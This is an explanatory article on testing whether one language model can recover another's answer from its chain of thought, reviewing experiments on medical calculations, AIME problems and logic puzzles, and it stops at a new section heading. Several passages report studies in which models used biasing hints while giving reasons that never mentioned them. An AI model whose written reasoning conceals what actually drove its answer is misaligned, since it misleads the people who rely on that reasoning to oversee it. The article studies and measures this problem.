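# Giving one model's chain of thought to another to test whether the answer can be recovered

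## What it means to give one model's reasoning to another

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its final answer. Models answer many hard questions more accurately when they write one first, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones, usually between markers that separate the reasoning from the reply. Safety researchers also read chains of thought for signs of deception, and engineers pass them to other models to check, continue or learn from. These uses assume that the text contains information another reader can use.

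A direct way to test that assumption is to give the text to a different model, often a weaker one, and see whether it reaches the same answer. The model that produced the reasoning is the writer (also called the provider, sender, generator or teacher), and the model that receives it is the reader (also called the receiver, evaluator or student). Answer recoverability is the degree to which a reader can reach the writer's answer by using the writer's reasoning. A reader can score high by following the argument, by copying an answer from its last line, or by already knowing the answer. Whether the test can distinguish these cases depends on how it is set up.

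### The procedure

An algebra question in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a good example. Among an invented people called the Huhulians, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. Of the five answer options, (D) is 7.2%.

The writer receives this question, repeats the two figures, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and ends its reasoning by stating that the correct choice is (D), which it then gives as its answer. The experimenter copies the reasoning, without the final reply, into the reader's context, which is the text a model uses to produce its next word. The reader then answers, and the experimenter records whether the two answers match. The experimenter repeats this with a hundred or more questions.

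Experiments differ in where they put the copied reasoning. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) puts the writer's text after the problem, between the markers that normally open and close the reader's own reasoning. The reader then answers as if it had just finished thinking. This is the usual form of a transplant, the general term for placing a writer's reasoning in a reader's context. *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) instead puts the text in an ordinary prompt under the label "Logic", adds the question, and tells the reader to answer using the logic provided. Both arrangements probably make the reader more likely to accept the reasoning, the first because nothing marks the text as someone else's and the second because the prompt tells the reader to rely on it. Neither is a good guide to what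 a sceptical reader would do with the same text.

### Choices that change what a score means

Most experimenters show the reading model both the question and the reasoning. This makes sense if one model is meant to help another, but the reader can ignore the reasoning and solve the problem itself. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) prevented this in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write reasoning and then answer from it without seeing the question. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, training raised its accuracy from 19.6% to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a version that could still see the question. As training went on, the reasoning it wrote also made the right answer more probable for three models from other families, including the small, old GPT-2.

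A chain of thought often opens by repeating the question, so withholding the question from the second model often fails to hide it. The Huhulian text opens this way, and a reader given only that text could redo the sum from its first lines.

The closing line of that text also causes a problem, because it states the final answer and a reader that copies it gets full marks without following the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues remark that their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps. To prevent copying, Pal and colleagues had a separate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, delete the sentences that gave the answer from each chain of thought and keep the "hints" word for word. But answers are hard to separate from hints. Deleting the sentence that names choice (D) still leaves 7.2% in the text, and the question lists 7.2% as an option. Deleting that figure too leaves the reader with one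 multiplication to do. A correct answer then shows that the reader can multiply two numbers, but not that it can work out which numbers to multiply.

An experimenter can also pass on only a prefix, the first part of the text up to a chosen point. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In the forced-answer condition, the experimenters close the reasoning at the cut, and the reader must answer at once. In the continued-reasoning condition, the reader may continue from the cut before answering. Given only the first sentence about the Huhulians, a reader under a forced answer has to guess or do the whole sum without writing out any steps, while a reader that may continue will quite likely finish the problem. A right answer in the forced condition is therefore mainly evidence about the prefix, at least where the reader could not have answered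 alone. If the reader was allowed to continue, a right answer is evidence about the prefix and the reader together, and may owe little to the prefix.

Success can be measured by correctness, which compares the reader's answer with the answer key, or by agreement, which compares it with the writer's answer, right or wrong. Agreement is the right measure of recoverability. Suppose the writer mistakenly chose (C), and a reader that would have chosen the correct answer, (D), by itself chose (C) after reading the writer's reasoning. Correctness falls, even though the reader recovered the writer's answer.

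Aggarwal and colleagues argue, mostly convincingly, that agreement is most informative where the writer is wrong. Two models that both answer correctly may both know the answer, whereas a reader is unlikely to make the writer's particular mistake by chance. With five options, two models that are both wrong will match about one time in four if they pick among the wrong options at random; with a free numerical answer, they will hardly ever match. Models can also share mistakes for reasons other than chance. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, avoid choosing between correctness and agreement by measuring transfer only on problems that all their writers solved, where the two coincide. The design is clean, but it excludes the wrong answers, which are the better evidence.

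### The no-reasoning baseline and the recovery gain

The no-reasoning baseline is the reader's result on the same questions without the writer's reasoning. The recovery gain is the reader's result with the reasoning minus that baseline. If the reader agrees with the writer 85% of the time with the reasoning and 80% without it, the recovery gain is only 5 percentage points.

Suppose that the two models agree on 60% of questions when the reader has only the question, and on 85% when it also has the text. The recovery gain is 25 percentage points. The models disagreed on 40% of questions to begin with and now disagree on 15%, so the text has removed 25 of every 40 disagreements:

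(85 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 62.5%

This fraction helps compare readers that start from different levels of agreement. A rise from 90% to 95% is only 5 points, but it removes half of the disagreements. Both the rise in points and the fraction are net figures. For example, agreement over a hundred questions could rise from 60% to 85% because the text settled 30 disagreements and created 5 new ones.

Even for one reader, baselines differ greatly from task to task. For part of their study, Aggarwal and colleagues kept only questions that all four writers had answered correctly, so any correct answer from the reader matched the writer's. Without any writer's text, the reader Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 563 of 602 such questions about everyday common sense (94%) but 304 of 833 from GSM8K (36%). A writer's text could therefore raise its accuracy by at most 6 points on the common-sense questions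 and 64 points on GSM8K.

The baseline also has to match the condition. Pal and colleagues use an empty chain of thought, with nothing between the two markers, which is the right comparison when the reader must answer immediately. The choice of baseline matters little on their medical calculations, where their five models averaged 29% correct with empty reasoning and 32% with their own. But if the reader may continue the reasoning, the fair comparison is the same reader working through the problem from scratch. Comparing against an empty chain of thought would attribute gains from the reader's own reasoning to the writer's.

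### Three questions about one text

A large recovery gain, if properly measured, shows that the second model can get the answer from the first model's reasoning. It does not show whether the first model used that reasoning to reach the answer, or whether a person can follow the reasoning.

Researchers usually call the last property legibility, but they define it differently. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish a score from 0 to 4, assigned by a language model, for whether a human with the user's language abilities can follow the reasoning without outside help. Roytburg and colleagues instead measure how easily weaker models can work with the text, and warn that this could differ from what people find legible.

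Text that looks easy to read can also mislead people. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people two models' reasoning on simple word problems and asked which of four earlier sentences would, if removed, change a given later one. The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that the wording was a fairly good guide to which steps mattered in wrong solutions, but hardly any guide in right ones. Conversely, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, recount earlier work in which some models' reasoning contained passages that looked like nonsense to people, and removing those passages made the models considerably worse.

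Whether the writer used the text is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the writer's answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples that biased them towards a particular answer. The models gave that answer and justified it on other grounds, without mentioning the bias. In a 2025 follow-up, Anthropic added hints to questions for reasoning models. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut a model's own reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with dots to see how its answers changed. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science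 questions. Dots brought no improvement over having no reasoning, and rewording did little harm. Lanham and colleagues concede that none of these tests can prove a text faithful without an independent view of the model's real process.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful and still allow the answer to be recovered from it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured some wrong option. For each of 40 questions, they picked a chain of thought in which the model chose that option and never mentioned the hint. They then gave the same model the question without the hint, along with longer and longer portions of that text. The model tended to give the hinted answer more often as they included more sentences. So the wrong answer was recoverable from a text that never stated the real reason for it. Viteri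 and colleagues acknowledge that under their own method, too, a text may be sufficient for the answer even if the model had worked the answer out beforehand and written a justification afterwards.

Faithfulness tests can't show whether a second model could recover the answer from the reasoning, because the same model writes and reads the text. On the easiest science set, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested scored 96% with or without reasoning, and altering the reasoning hardly changed its answers, which suggests that it barely relied on the text. A weaker model that doesn't know the science might still be able to get the answers from that reasoning.

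A writer may also depend heavily on text that another model would struggle to follow, because the writer skips steps that it fills in from its own knowledge or uses words in a way peculiar to its training. Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs, from the same starting model and on the same data, each developed their own linguistic habits. The rewording test offers some reassurance, since accuracy held up without the original phrasing, but the writer itself read the reworded text. How much another reader gets depends on what that reader already knows, which formal measures of "usable information" make precise, so finding out requires testing an actual second reader.

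## Five reasoning models answering from one another's reasoning

Pal and colleagues tested whether a chain of thought captures something general about a problem or only the habits of the model that wrote it, by giving the same text to several models and counting how often their answers matched. They used five open models: Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, OpenThinker-7B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each model took a turn as writer, and all five, including the writer, acted as readers.

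### Tasks and conditions

The first task is medical arithmetic. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 questions, each pairing a patient note with a request for one clinical value, such as an LDL cholesterol concentration or a risk score. A model has to recall the right formula or scoring rule, find the patient's values in a note that averages over 500 words, and calculate the answer. Pal and colleagues drew 100 of these questions at random.

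In the second task, instruction induction, the model gets five pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write the instruction that connects them. Pal and colleagues took eight tasks from an existing collection and wrote twelve harder ones, such as "find the word with the most vowels and return its consonant count". They used five questions for each of the 20 tasks, which made another 100 questions.

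Both tasks used four conditions, which differed only in the text between the markers that open and close the reader's reasoning. In the empty condition, there was no text. In the second, the reader had its own reasoning, written either by always choosing the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) or by sampling with some randomness. In the third, it had another model's reasoning, and in the fourth, it had an "ensemble" text that several models wrote together. The reader then had to answer immediately.

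### What the answer filter misses

Cheng and colleagues found that readers forced to answer competition mathematics problems immediately usually became correct only when the answer had appeared in the text. To guard against such copying, Pal and colleagues used o4-mini to filter out answer sentences. Their prompt defines an answer sentence as one that "directly states the final answer, solution, result, or conclusion".

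The prompt contains the chain of thought but neither the question nor the writer's answer, so o4-mini has to work out from the text which number is the final one. It can also only keep or delete whole sentences. Suppose a question asks for LDL cholesterol, and the writer's text contains the line "200 − 50 − 30 = 120 mg/dL", which is both a step in the calculation and the answer. Deleting the line removes the step, but keeping it lets the reader copy 120. Long chains of thought are harder to edit because the writer often rechecks a result by working it out again, which leaves the answer in several places.

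Other experimenters have used stricter methods. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a model that checks hints for mathematics problems is given the correct answer and flags any hint that states it or an equivalent expression. A recoverability test would need to supply the writer's answer instead, because otherwise a text that revealed a wrong answer would pass. Roytburg and colleagues checked their results using only the text before the correct answer first appears, which avoids having to classify individual sentences.

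Pal and colleagues also tested their readers on the unfiltered texts, which gives a rough idea of how much copying the filter prevented. The 1.5B model answered 10% of the medical questions correctly with empty reasoning, 39% with GPT-OSS-20B's full text and 26% with the filtered text. Removing the stated answers therefore removed 13 of the 29 points it had gained. It also lost 7 points when the writer was QwQ-32B or DAPO-Qwen-32B. With texts from these three writers, the four larger readers' scores changed by at most 6 points, which could be noise on 100 questions. The larger readers could presumably work out the answers from the reasoning without seeing them stated.

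When the 1.5B model wrote the reasoning, removing its stated answers helped the other models, which could no longer copy answers that were usually wrong. QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 22% with the full text to 30% with the filtered text.

Even a perfect filter would leave in the formula and the patient's values, which are most of what a model needs to answer questions on this benchmark. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) added the relevant formula or scoring rule to each question and changed nothing else. GLM-4.6V's accuracy rose from 52% to 81.5%, and GLM-4.7's rose from 36% to 85.5% on a smaller sample. A reader in the experiment by Pal and colleagues may therefore reach its answer because of a line that names the right equation. The equation is part of the reasoning, but using it is much easier than following a long argument.

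### Agreement among the readers

Pal and colleagues call their main measure consistency. For a question x and a text z, let aᵢ be the answer that reader i gives after reading z, and let I(aᵢ, aⱼ) be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. They report the average over pairs of readers, which for five readers is:

consistency(x, z) = (1/10) × Σ I(aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over the ten pairs

This formula compares the readers' answers with one another. Answer recoverability would instead compare each aⱼ with the writer's original answer, which the formula does not include. Consistency can therefore be 100% even when no reader recovers the writer's answer. Suppose the writer sets out the LDL sum correctly but makes a mistake at the end and answers 130. The filter removes the 130, and all five readers, including the writer rereading its own filtered text, do the subtraction and answer 120.

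The two measures probably move together in practice, and four of the ten pairs include the model that wrote the reasoning. These pairs agreed more often than pairs without the writer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar gap when a separate model predicted how a question-answering model would reply to a new question about the same passage. When the predictor saw the reasoning that Llama 3 8B had written for an earlier question, its predictions improved by 24.0 percentage points for Llama's own replies and by 18.2 for other models' replies, so most of the benefit carried over.

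On the medical questions, consistency rose from a baseline of 25% to 66% when the models read the same text, which removed a little over half of the disagreements. Four of the five models descend from Alibaba's Qwen models, and this may itself raise agreement. When Pal and colleagues had one model answer from two of its own chains of thought, one greedy and one sampled, the answers matched only 20% to about 50% of the time. This is less than the agreement between different models reading the same text, so on these questions the choice of text seems to matter more than the choice of model reading it.

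Much of this agreement was on wrong answers. Pal and colleagues plot the share without giving figures, but we can calculate a minimum from their other results. Two readers can agree on the right answer only when both are right, so their rate of correct agreement can't exceed their average accuracy, which was never above 41% on this task. At least 25 of the 66 percentage points of agreement, or more than a third, must therefore be on wrong answers. Since the answers are mostly free-form numbers, two readers are unlikely to give the same wrong one by chance, so this is the best evidence in the experiment that the readers were using the text.

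Some of those wrong answers may actually be right. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the code behind the benchmark's answer key, including a misspelt variable that dropped the liver-disease points from one risk score for every patient who should have had them. Pal and colleagues repeated their analysis with a corrected key and saw the same trends in consistency. That is little reassurance, because consistency is measured without the key, and a new key could only change which agreements count as correct.

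Pal and colleagues also score answers more strictly than the benchmark does. They require an exact match, while Khandekar and colleagues accept an answer within 5% of the key on 607 of the benchmark's 1,047 questions, mainly those that call for a formula. Two models that round differently therefore count as disagreeing. Models that read the same text see the same intermediate figures and probably round them the same way, so shared rounding may account for part of the rise from 25% to 66%.

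The result for instruction induction, a rise from 54% to 62% with ensemble reasoning, is on a different scale. Pal and colleagues compared answers with BERTScore, which turns words into vectors and matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other. The 62% is an average similarity between pairs of instructions, not the share of pairs that gave the same instruction. "Return the number of vowels" and "return the number of consonants" would score as very similar despite being different rules. The measure also barely separates good models from bad ones. With empty reasoning, the 1.5B model scored 53% against the correct instructions and the best 32B model scored 57%. The 8-point rise is therefore hard to interpret, and most of the evidence comes from the medical questions.

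### Strong readers with weak reasoning

The accuracy figures show whether a capable reader ignores bad reasoning. Each row below is one filtered text on the medical questions, and each column is a reader. Where the writer and reader are the same, the model answers from its own reasoning.

| Writer of the text | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
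| None (empty) | 10% | 18% | 45% | 36% | 38% | 29% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14% | 15% | 24% | 30% | 34% | 23% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 21% | 24% | 26% | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26% | 44% | 43% | 40% | 44% | 39% |
| QwQ 32B | 34% | 37% | 39% | 38% | 37% | 37% |
| DAPO 32B | 31% | 40% | 39% | 40% | 41% | 38% |

GPT-OSS-20B answered 45% of the questions correctly with no reasoning and 24% with the 1.5B model's reasoning. Given OpenThinker-7B's reasoning, models that had scored between 10% and 45% on their own all scored between 21% and 26%, close to OpenThinker-7B's own 24%. With QwQ-32B's reasoning, the readers' scores were also close to one another and to QwQ-32B's own, but higher. In both cases, a reader's accuracy depended far more on which model wrote the reasoning than on which model read it.

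The 1.5B model's text influenced readers less. The two 32B readers lost only 6 and 4 points with it, and readers' scores still ranged from 14% to 34%. Weak readers gained a lot from better writers. OpenThinker-7B, for example, rose from 18% alone to 44% with GPT-OSS-20B's text, matching GPT-OSS-20B's own score.

A model allowed to continue reasoning might have caught some of the mistakes. The losses are best interpreted as the effect of making a model accept poor reasoning, as a pipeline would if it passed reasoning along to save computation.

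### Composing a text from several models

If a text is full of one model's quirks, other models may have trouble using it. Pal and colleagues tried to smooth these out by having models write together, with two as generators and a third as evaluator. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The generators read the question and the reasoning so far, and each proposes three continuations of at most 15 tokens, or roughly eleven words.
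2. The evaluator computes the perplexity of every candidate, a measure of how surprising it finds the words.
3. The candidate with the lowest perplexity joins the text.
4. The generators read the longer text and propose again, until one of them produces the marker that ends reasoning or the text reaches a maximum length.

For a candidate s of m tokens, the perplexity is:

perplexity(s) = exp( −(1/m) × Σ log p(sₜ | question, text so far, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) )

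Perplexity is 2 if the evaluator gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. The rule therefore favours whatever the evaluator itself would be most likely to write, without checking whether each step is correct.

Ensemble texts produced the highest consistency on the medical questions, especially with GPT-OSS-20B as the evaluator, but did little for accuracy. Readers averaged 38% to 40% accuracy with the three ensembles and 39% with GPT-OSS-20B's text alone. The weakest reader, the 1.5B model, may be an exception, since it reached 39% with one ensemble and no more than 34% with any single writer's filtered text. On instruction induction, the best ensemble used GPT-OSS-20B as a generator, so no arrangement worked best on both tasks.

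The gain in consistency is also limited as evidence about outside readers. Three of the five readers helped produce each ensemble text, as generator or evaluator. Only one of the ten pairs averaged consists of two models that took no part, compared with six when a single model writes. Readers may agree more often just because more of them are reading text that they wrote or chose. Testing new models that had no part in producing the texts would settle the question.

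### Training that raises agreement without accuracy

Pal and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning easier for other models to use. They trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with GRPO, a method that samples several solutions to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They then gave the five readers each model's reasoning from before and after training.

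Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's own accuracy rose from 12% to 45%, its readers' accuracy from 25% to 44%, and their consistency from 25% to 46%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's own accuracy rose from 11% to 18% and its readers' consistency from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy barely changed, from 30% to 29%.

By the same reasoning as above, at least 10 of the 39 points of extra agreement in the DeepSeek case must be on wrong answers. The rest may be on correct answers, because the readers may have gone from getting different questions right to getting the same ones right. A developer who used agreement as a sign of better reasoning would have seen a large improvement here and misjudged its value to readers.

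The starting consistency of 11% is oddly low. Two readers that each answered 30% of questions correctly, independently of each other, would agree on 9% through correct answers alone. Real models do find the same questions easy, and in the main experiment consistency was about 25% at a similar accuracy. Something in the untrained model's text was making its readers disagree, and part of the rise to 39% may come from removing that problem. Llama started from a more typical consistency, so its rise is probably a better guide to what training does, though two small models are weak evidence for a general rule.

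### Ratings from fifteen people

Pal and colleagues tested whether agreement among models matches what people find clear. They showed reasoning on ten medical questions to 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare, each of whom saw five examples. The reasoning came from GPT-OSS-20B alone, DAPO-Qwen-32B alone, and two ensembles. Participants rated how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed, and how confident they were that they had understood. They also ranked the texts overall.

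Configurations with higher consistency received better ratings, and Pal and colleagues conclude that consistency predicts human preference better than accuracy does. But the correlation is based on only four configurations, and average reader accuracy varied only from 38% to 40% across them, so the comparison could hardly show whether accuracy predicts preference. The small p-values also deserve little weight, because the significance tests count 375 pairs for each comparison, while 15 people looking at five examples each can supply no more than 75 independent ones.

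The participants also never had to use the reasoning to answer the questions. Pal and colleagues explain that many participants lacked the medical knowledge to do so. That is a fair reason to ask for ratings instead, but it leaves open whether the preferred texts would have helped anyone. The models' results give some reason for doubt. People rated GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning 1.16 points less clear than DAPO-Qwen-32B's on a five-point scale, yet model readers did about equally well with either. GPT-OSS-20B ran at its low reasoning setting, so its texts were probably terse, and terseness may affect people's ratings more than models' answers.

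Hong and Roth also found that fluent explanations can be less useful to a model than stiff ones. Template sentences that quoted the most influential line of a passage improved a model's predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, but the improvement fell to about 2 points when another model rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose.

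## Revealing the reasoning a tenth at a time

Pal and colleagues deleted the answer sentences from each chain of thought and gave readers what was left. Cheng and colleagues left the answers in but revealed each chain a tenth at a time. They recorded when the reader first got the problem right and when the text first stated the correct answer. A reader that gets the problem right before the text states the answer can't have copied it.

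### Models, problems and conditions

Three models wrote the reasoning: Qwen3-4B, a later "thinking" version of it, and GPT-OSS-20B. Four models with lower scores read it: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, SmolLM3-3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Every reader received every writer's text, which makes twelve pairs. The Llama model has twice as many parameters as two of the writers, but it solved only 37% of the AIME problems on its own, while every writer solved at least 70%.

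AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Cheng and colleagues used the 90 problems from 2024 to 2026. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with ten options each. ZebraLogic has puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, the name and phone model of the person in each of several houses. An answer counts as correct only if every cell in the solution grid is right.

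Each writer produced one chain per problem. Cheng and colleagues cut each chain at sentence boundaries into ten parts of similar length, then gave the reader prefixes that grew one part at a time, from an empty prefix to the whole chain. The reader answered from each prefix in both the forced-answer and the continued-reasoning condition, after a cue such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is:". It made five attempts each time, and its most common answer was used.

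Comparing what the reader does when it may continue the reasoning with what it does when forced to answer immediately helps to distinguish copying from reasoning with the text's help. Suppose a reader fails with no text and succeeds from the 40% prefix when it may continue, but when forced to answer, succeeds only at 70%, where the writer states the result. The 40% prefix contained no answer to copy, and the reader had failed alone, so the text probably helped it reason. If the reader had been right with the empty prefix, its own knowledge would have been enough.

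### Results with the full chain

When given the complete chain, the readers scored almost as well as the writers. Averaged over the twelve pairs and both conditions, the gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. Without it, the readers had trailed by about 43, 23 and 62 points, respectively. Part of the remaining ZebraLogic gap seems to come from answers in the wrong format.

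A complete chain usually states its answer, so a reader model could achieve this apparently near-perfect transfer by copying one line. The gaps also compare the models' accuracy, not whether they give the same answers. The reader could match the writer's score by solving different problems, although that is unlikely when the gaps are so small.

The shorter prefixes give a better idea of what the readers were doing:

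| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' accuracy alone | 70–84% | 76–83% | 80–96% |
| Readers' accuracy alone | 16–46% | 41–63% | 8–62% |
| Average gap with the full chain | 0.17 points | 0.46 points | 3.63 points |
| First correct answers that came before the stated answer, forced | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| First correct answers that came before the stated answer, continued | 88.1% | – | 77.1% |

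The last two rows cover only cases where the writer was right and the reader was right at least once.

### AIME: mostly copying when forced

When readers were forced to answer from each prefix on AIME, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the writer stated the answer. With Qwen3-4B as the writer, the four readers were also almost equally accurate at every prefix, even though their abilities differ a lot. If they had been finishing the calculation themselves, the stronger readers should have succeeded earlier.

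Some of the 94.5% may not be copying. Cheng and colleagues located the answer by searching the text for the correct number standing by itself. If the answer is 12, an unrelated 12 early in the working would count as a stated answer, and any later success would look like copying. Each prefix also adds a tenth of the chain, which is many lines in a long chain, so the last step of a calculation usually appears in the same tenth as its result. A reader that did the last addition itself would then become correct at the same prefix as one that copied the total.

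Deleting the answer from that prefix and running the reader again would show whether the reader can work out the answer or only copy it. Pal and colleagues did something close to this on medical questions, and their larger readers lost little accuracy. Readers may therefore copy an answer when it is stated but still be able to work it out when it isn't, at least when little work remains.

### MMLU-Pro: what the reader already knows

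On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct forced answers came before the writer stated the answer. The readers' scores already differed before they saw any of the chain, and the readers ranked in roughly the same order until near the end of it. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the readers' own knowledge and their habits in choosing among options.

The 64.4% probably overstates that knowledge. With ten options, a random guess is right one time in ten, and a reader that guesses again at several prefixes has several chances to be right once. The definition of a stated answer is also strict. A separate DeepSeek model located the answers and was told to count only complete, explicit statements, ignoring hints and partial narrowing. A passage that ruled out eight of the ten options would count as coming before the answer, even though it would leave a guessing reader only two options to choose from.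 The DeepSeek model applied the definition reliably, matching a manual check in all 50 cases, so any problem lies in the definition.

An earlier experiment from the same Munich group shows more exactly when the text takes over from the reader. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had seven models answer from one another's chains, also a tenth at a time. One set of questions, MNLI, asks whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They then estimated how much of the variation in accuracy came from the choice of reader and how much from the choice of chain:

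| Share of the chain revealed | Variation due to the reader | Variation due to the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.2% | 4.3% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 38.3% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 65.2% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the first half of the chain of thought had little effect on which combinations of chain and reader did well, and almost all of the effect came from the last tenth. Chen and colleagues suspect that the explicit conclusion at the end is responsible, but they didn't test this by removing it. On another set of questions, where the model picks the better of two explanations, the chain mattered more than the reader once at least 60% of it was revealed, so the late shift on MNLI is not a general rule.

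They also compared how the models spread probability over all the options with the answers of 100 people. Even after the full MNLI chain, 83.3% of the variation in how closely the two matched came from which model was the reader. Two readers can therefore read the same text and give the same answer but differ widely on how likely the other options are.

### ZebraLogic: most of the grid

On ZebraLogic, 40.1% of first correct forced answers came before the complete solution appeared. This figure can overstate how much the reader reasoned independently, because a writer usually fills in the grid gradually. Cheng and colleagues therefore also counted individual cells. On average, the text had stated 82.8% of them by the time a forced reader first succeeded.

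That is often nearly the same as stating the answer. For example, a puzzle with five houses and four attributes has 20 cells. Each value belongs to exactly one house, so once the text has placed four of the five names, the fifth is obvious. If the text places four of the five values for every attribute, it has stated 16 cells, or 80%, and the reader can fill in the other four by elimination.

The share of cells seen varied widely, however. In 59.9% of cases the complete solution had already appeared, so the reader had presumably seen every cell. Readers in the remaining cases must have seen only about 57% of the cells on average, since the overall average was 82.8%. Elimination would rarely be enough to fill in the rest, except in small puzzles, so some forced readers were apparently making deductions without writing them down.

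When readers could continue the reasoning, they had seen an average of 37.7% of the cells at their first success. Those that succeeded before the complete solution appeared had seen about 19% on average. Some of these successes needed no help, since Qwen3-1.7B solved 62% of the puzzles alone. But the other three readers solved only 8% to 25% alone, so a few correct cells probably helped them.

### One AIME problem, step by step

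One of the 2024 problems shows how an incomplete chain can help. Alice and Bob take turns removing either 1 or 4 tokens from a stack of n, with Alice going first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the values of n up to 2024 for which Bob can force a win.

GPT-OSS-20B's chain begins by restating the game and giving the rule that a stack of n is losing for the player about to move if stacks of n − 1 and n − 4 are both winning for the player who faces them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had failed to solve this problem on its own but succeeded after reading an early prefix that contained little more than this rule.

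The rest of the solution is fairly mechanical. Applying the rule to small stacks shows that 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12 are losing for the player who moves first, so Bob wins exactly when n has remainder 0 or 2 when divided by 5. There are 404 numbers up to 2024 with remainder 0 and 405 with remainder 2, so the answer is 809.

A reader that may continue the reasoning can do all this from the opening rule, but one that must answer immediately would have to get from the rule to 809 without writing anything down. Its task gets easier as it sees more of the chain. After the small cases, it still has to find the pattern and count. Once it has the pattern, it only has to count, and once it has 404 and 405, it only has to add them. When the text contains 809, it can copy the answer. Only this last stage counts as a stated answer, although the reader has very little reasoning left to do once it sees the two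 totals.

Cheng and colleagues plot the results for one AIME chain that first states its answer at the 70% prefix. Readers forced to answer immediately are all wrong up to the 60% prefix and start to become correct at 70% or later, often several at the same prefix. When readers may continue the reasoning first, several are already correct by 60%, and they become correct at different prefixes.

### What helped before the answer appeared

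Across all the AIME chains, 88.1% of the readers' first correct answers under continued reasoning came before the chain stated the answer. The readers couldn't have copied these answers, but the text may not have helped with all of them. The readers could solve between 16% and 46% of the problems without any text, and the count doesn't exclude those problems.

Cheng and colleagues therefore picked out the cases in which the reader failed without a prefix but later succeeded with one that did not yet contain the answer. They found 494 such cases among the 1,080 combinations of chain and reader (90 problems for each of twelve pairs), or about 46%.

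They then had a DeepSeek model classify what each of these prefixes contributed:

- 235 (47.6%) mainly provided an approach, such as a useful equation, a way of splitting the problem into cases, or the rule in the token game.
- 234 (47.4%) mainly provided part of the derivation, such as an intermediate result.
- 25 (5.1%) were mixed or unclear.

The even split is approximate. Cheng and colleagues checked 50 labels by hand and agreed with 42, so about one label in six may be wrong. If most of the errors went in the same direction, the true split could be closer to two to one. Still, both kinds of help seem common, and a reader often needed only to learn how to begin.

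A prefix with part of the derivation can also leave a lot to do. Another 2024 problem asks for the number of triples of non-negative whole numbers a, b and c that add up to 300 and satisfy a second, more complicated equation. GPT-OSS-20B's prefix reduced that equation to

100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000

and the Llama reader went on to solve the problem. To do so, it had to find the triples that satisfy this equation. The neatest way is to notice that, together with a + b + c = 300, it is equivalent to (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0. At least one of the three numbers must therefore be 100, which gives 601 triples.

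Some of the 494 successes were probably luck. A reader gets a new set of attempts at every prefix, and its first correct majority counts as a success even if it gets the problem wrong at the next prefix. Suppose a reader has a 40% chance of solving a problem on any attempt, regardless of the text. It will be right in at least three of five attempts about 32% of the time. If it fails at the empty prefix, it has about a 90% chance of succeeding at one or more of the next six prefixes.

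One of the published examples looks like luck. The Llama reader failed the problem without a prefix, then solved it after reading only some remarks about which digits a number base allows. Giving the reader the empty prefix ten times would show how often it succeeds without any of the reasoning. The text clearly helps, because the average scores generally rise as the prefix gets longer, and luck alone would not produce that. But it probably helps in fewer than 494 cases.

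### Agreement as a stopping rule

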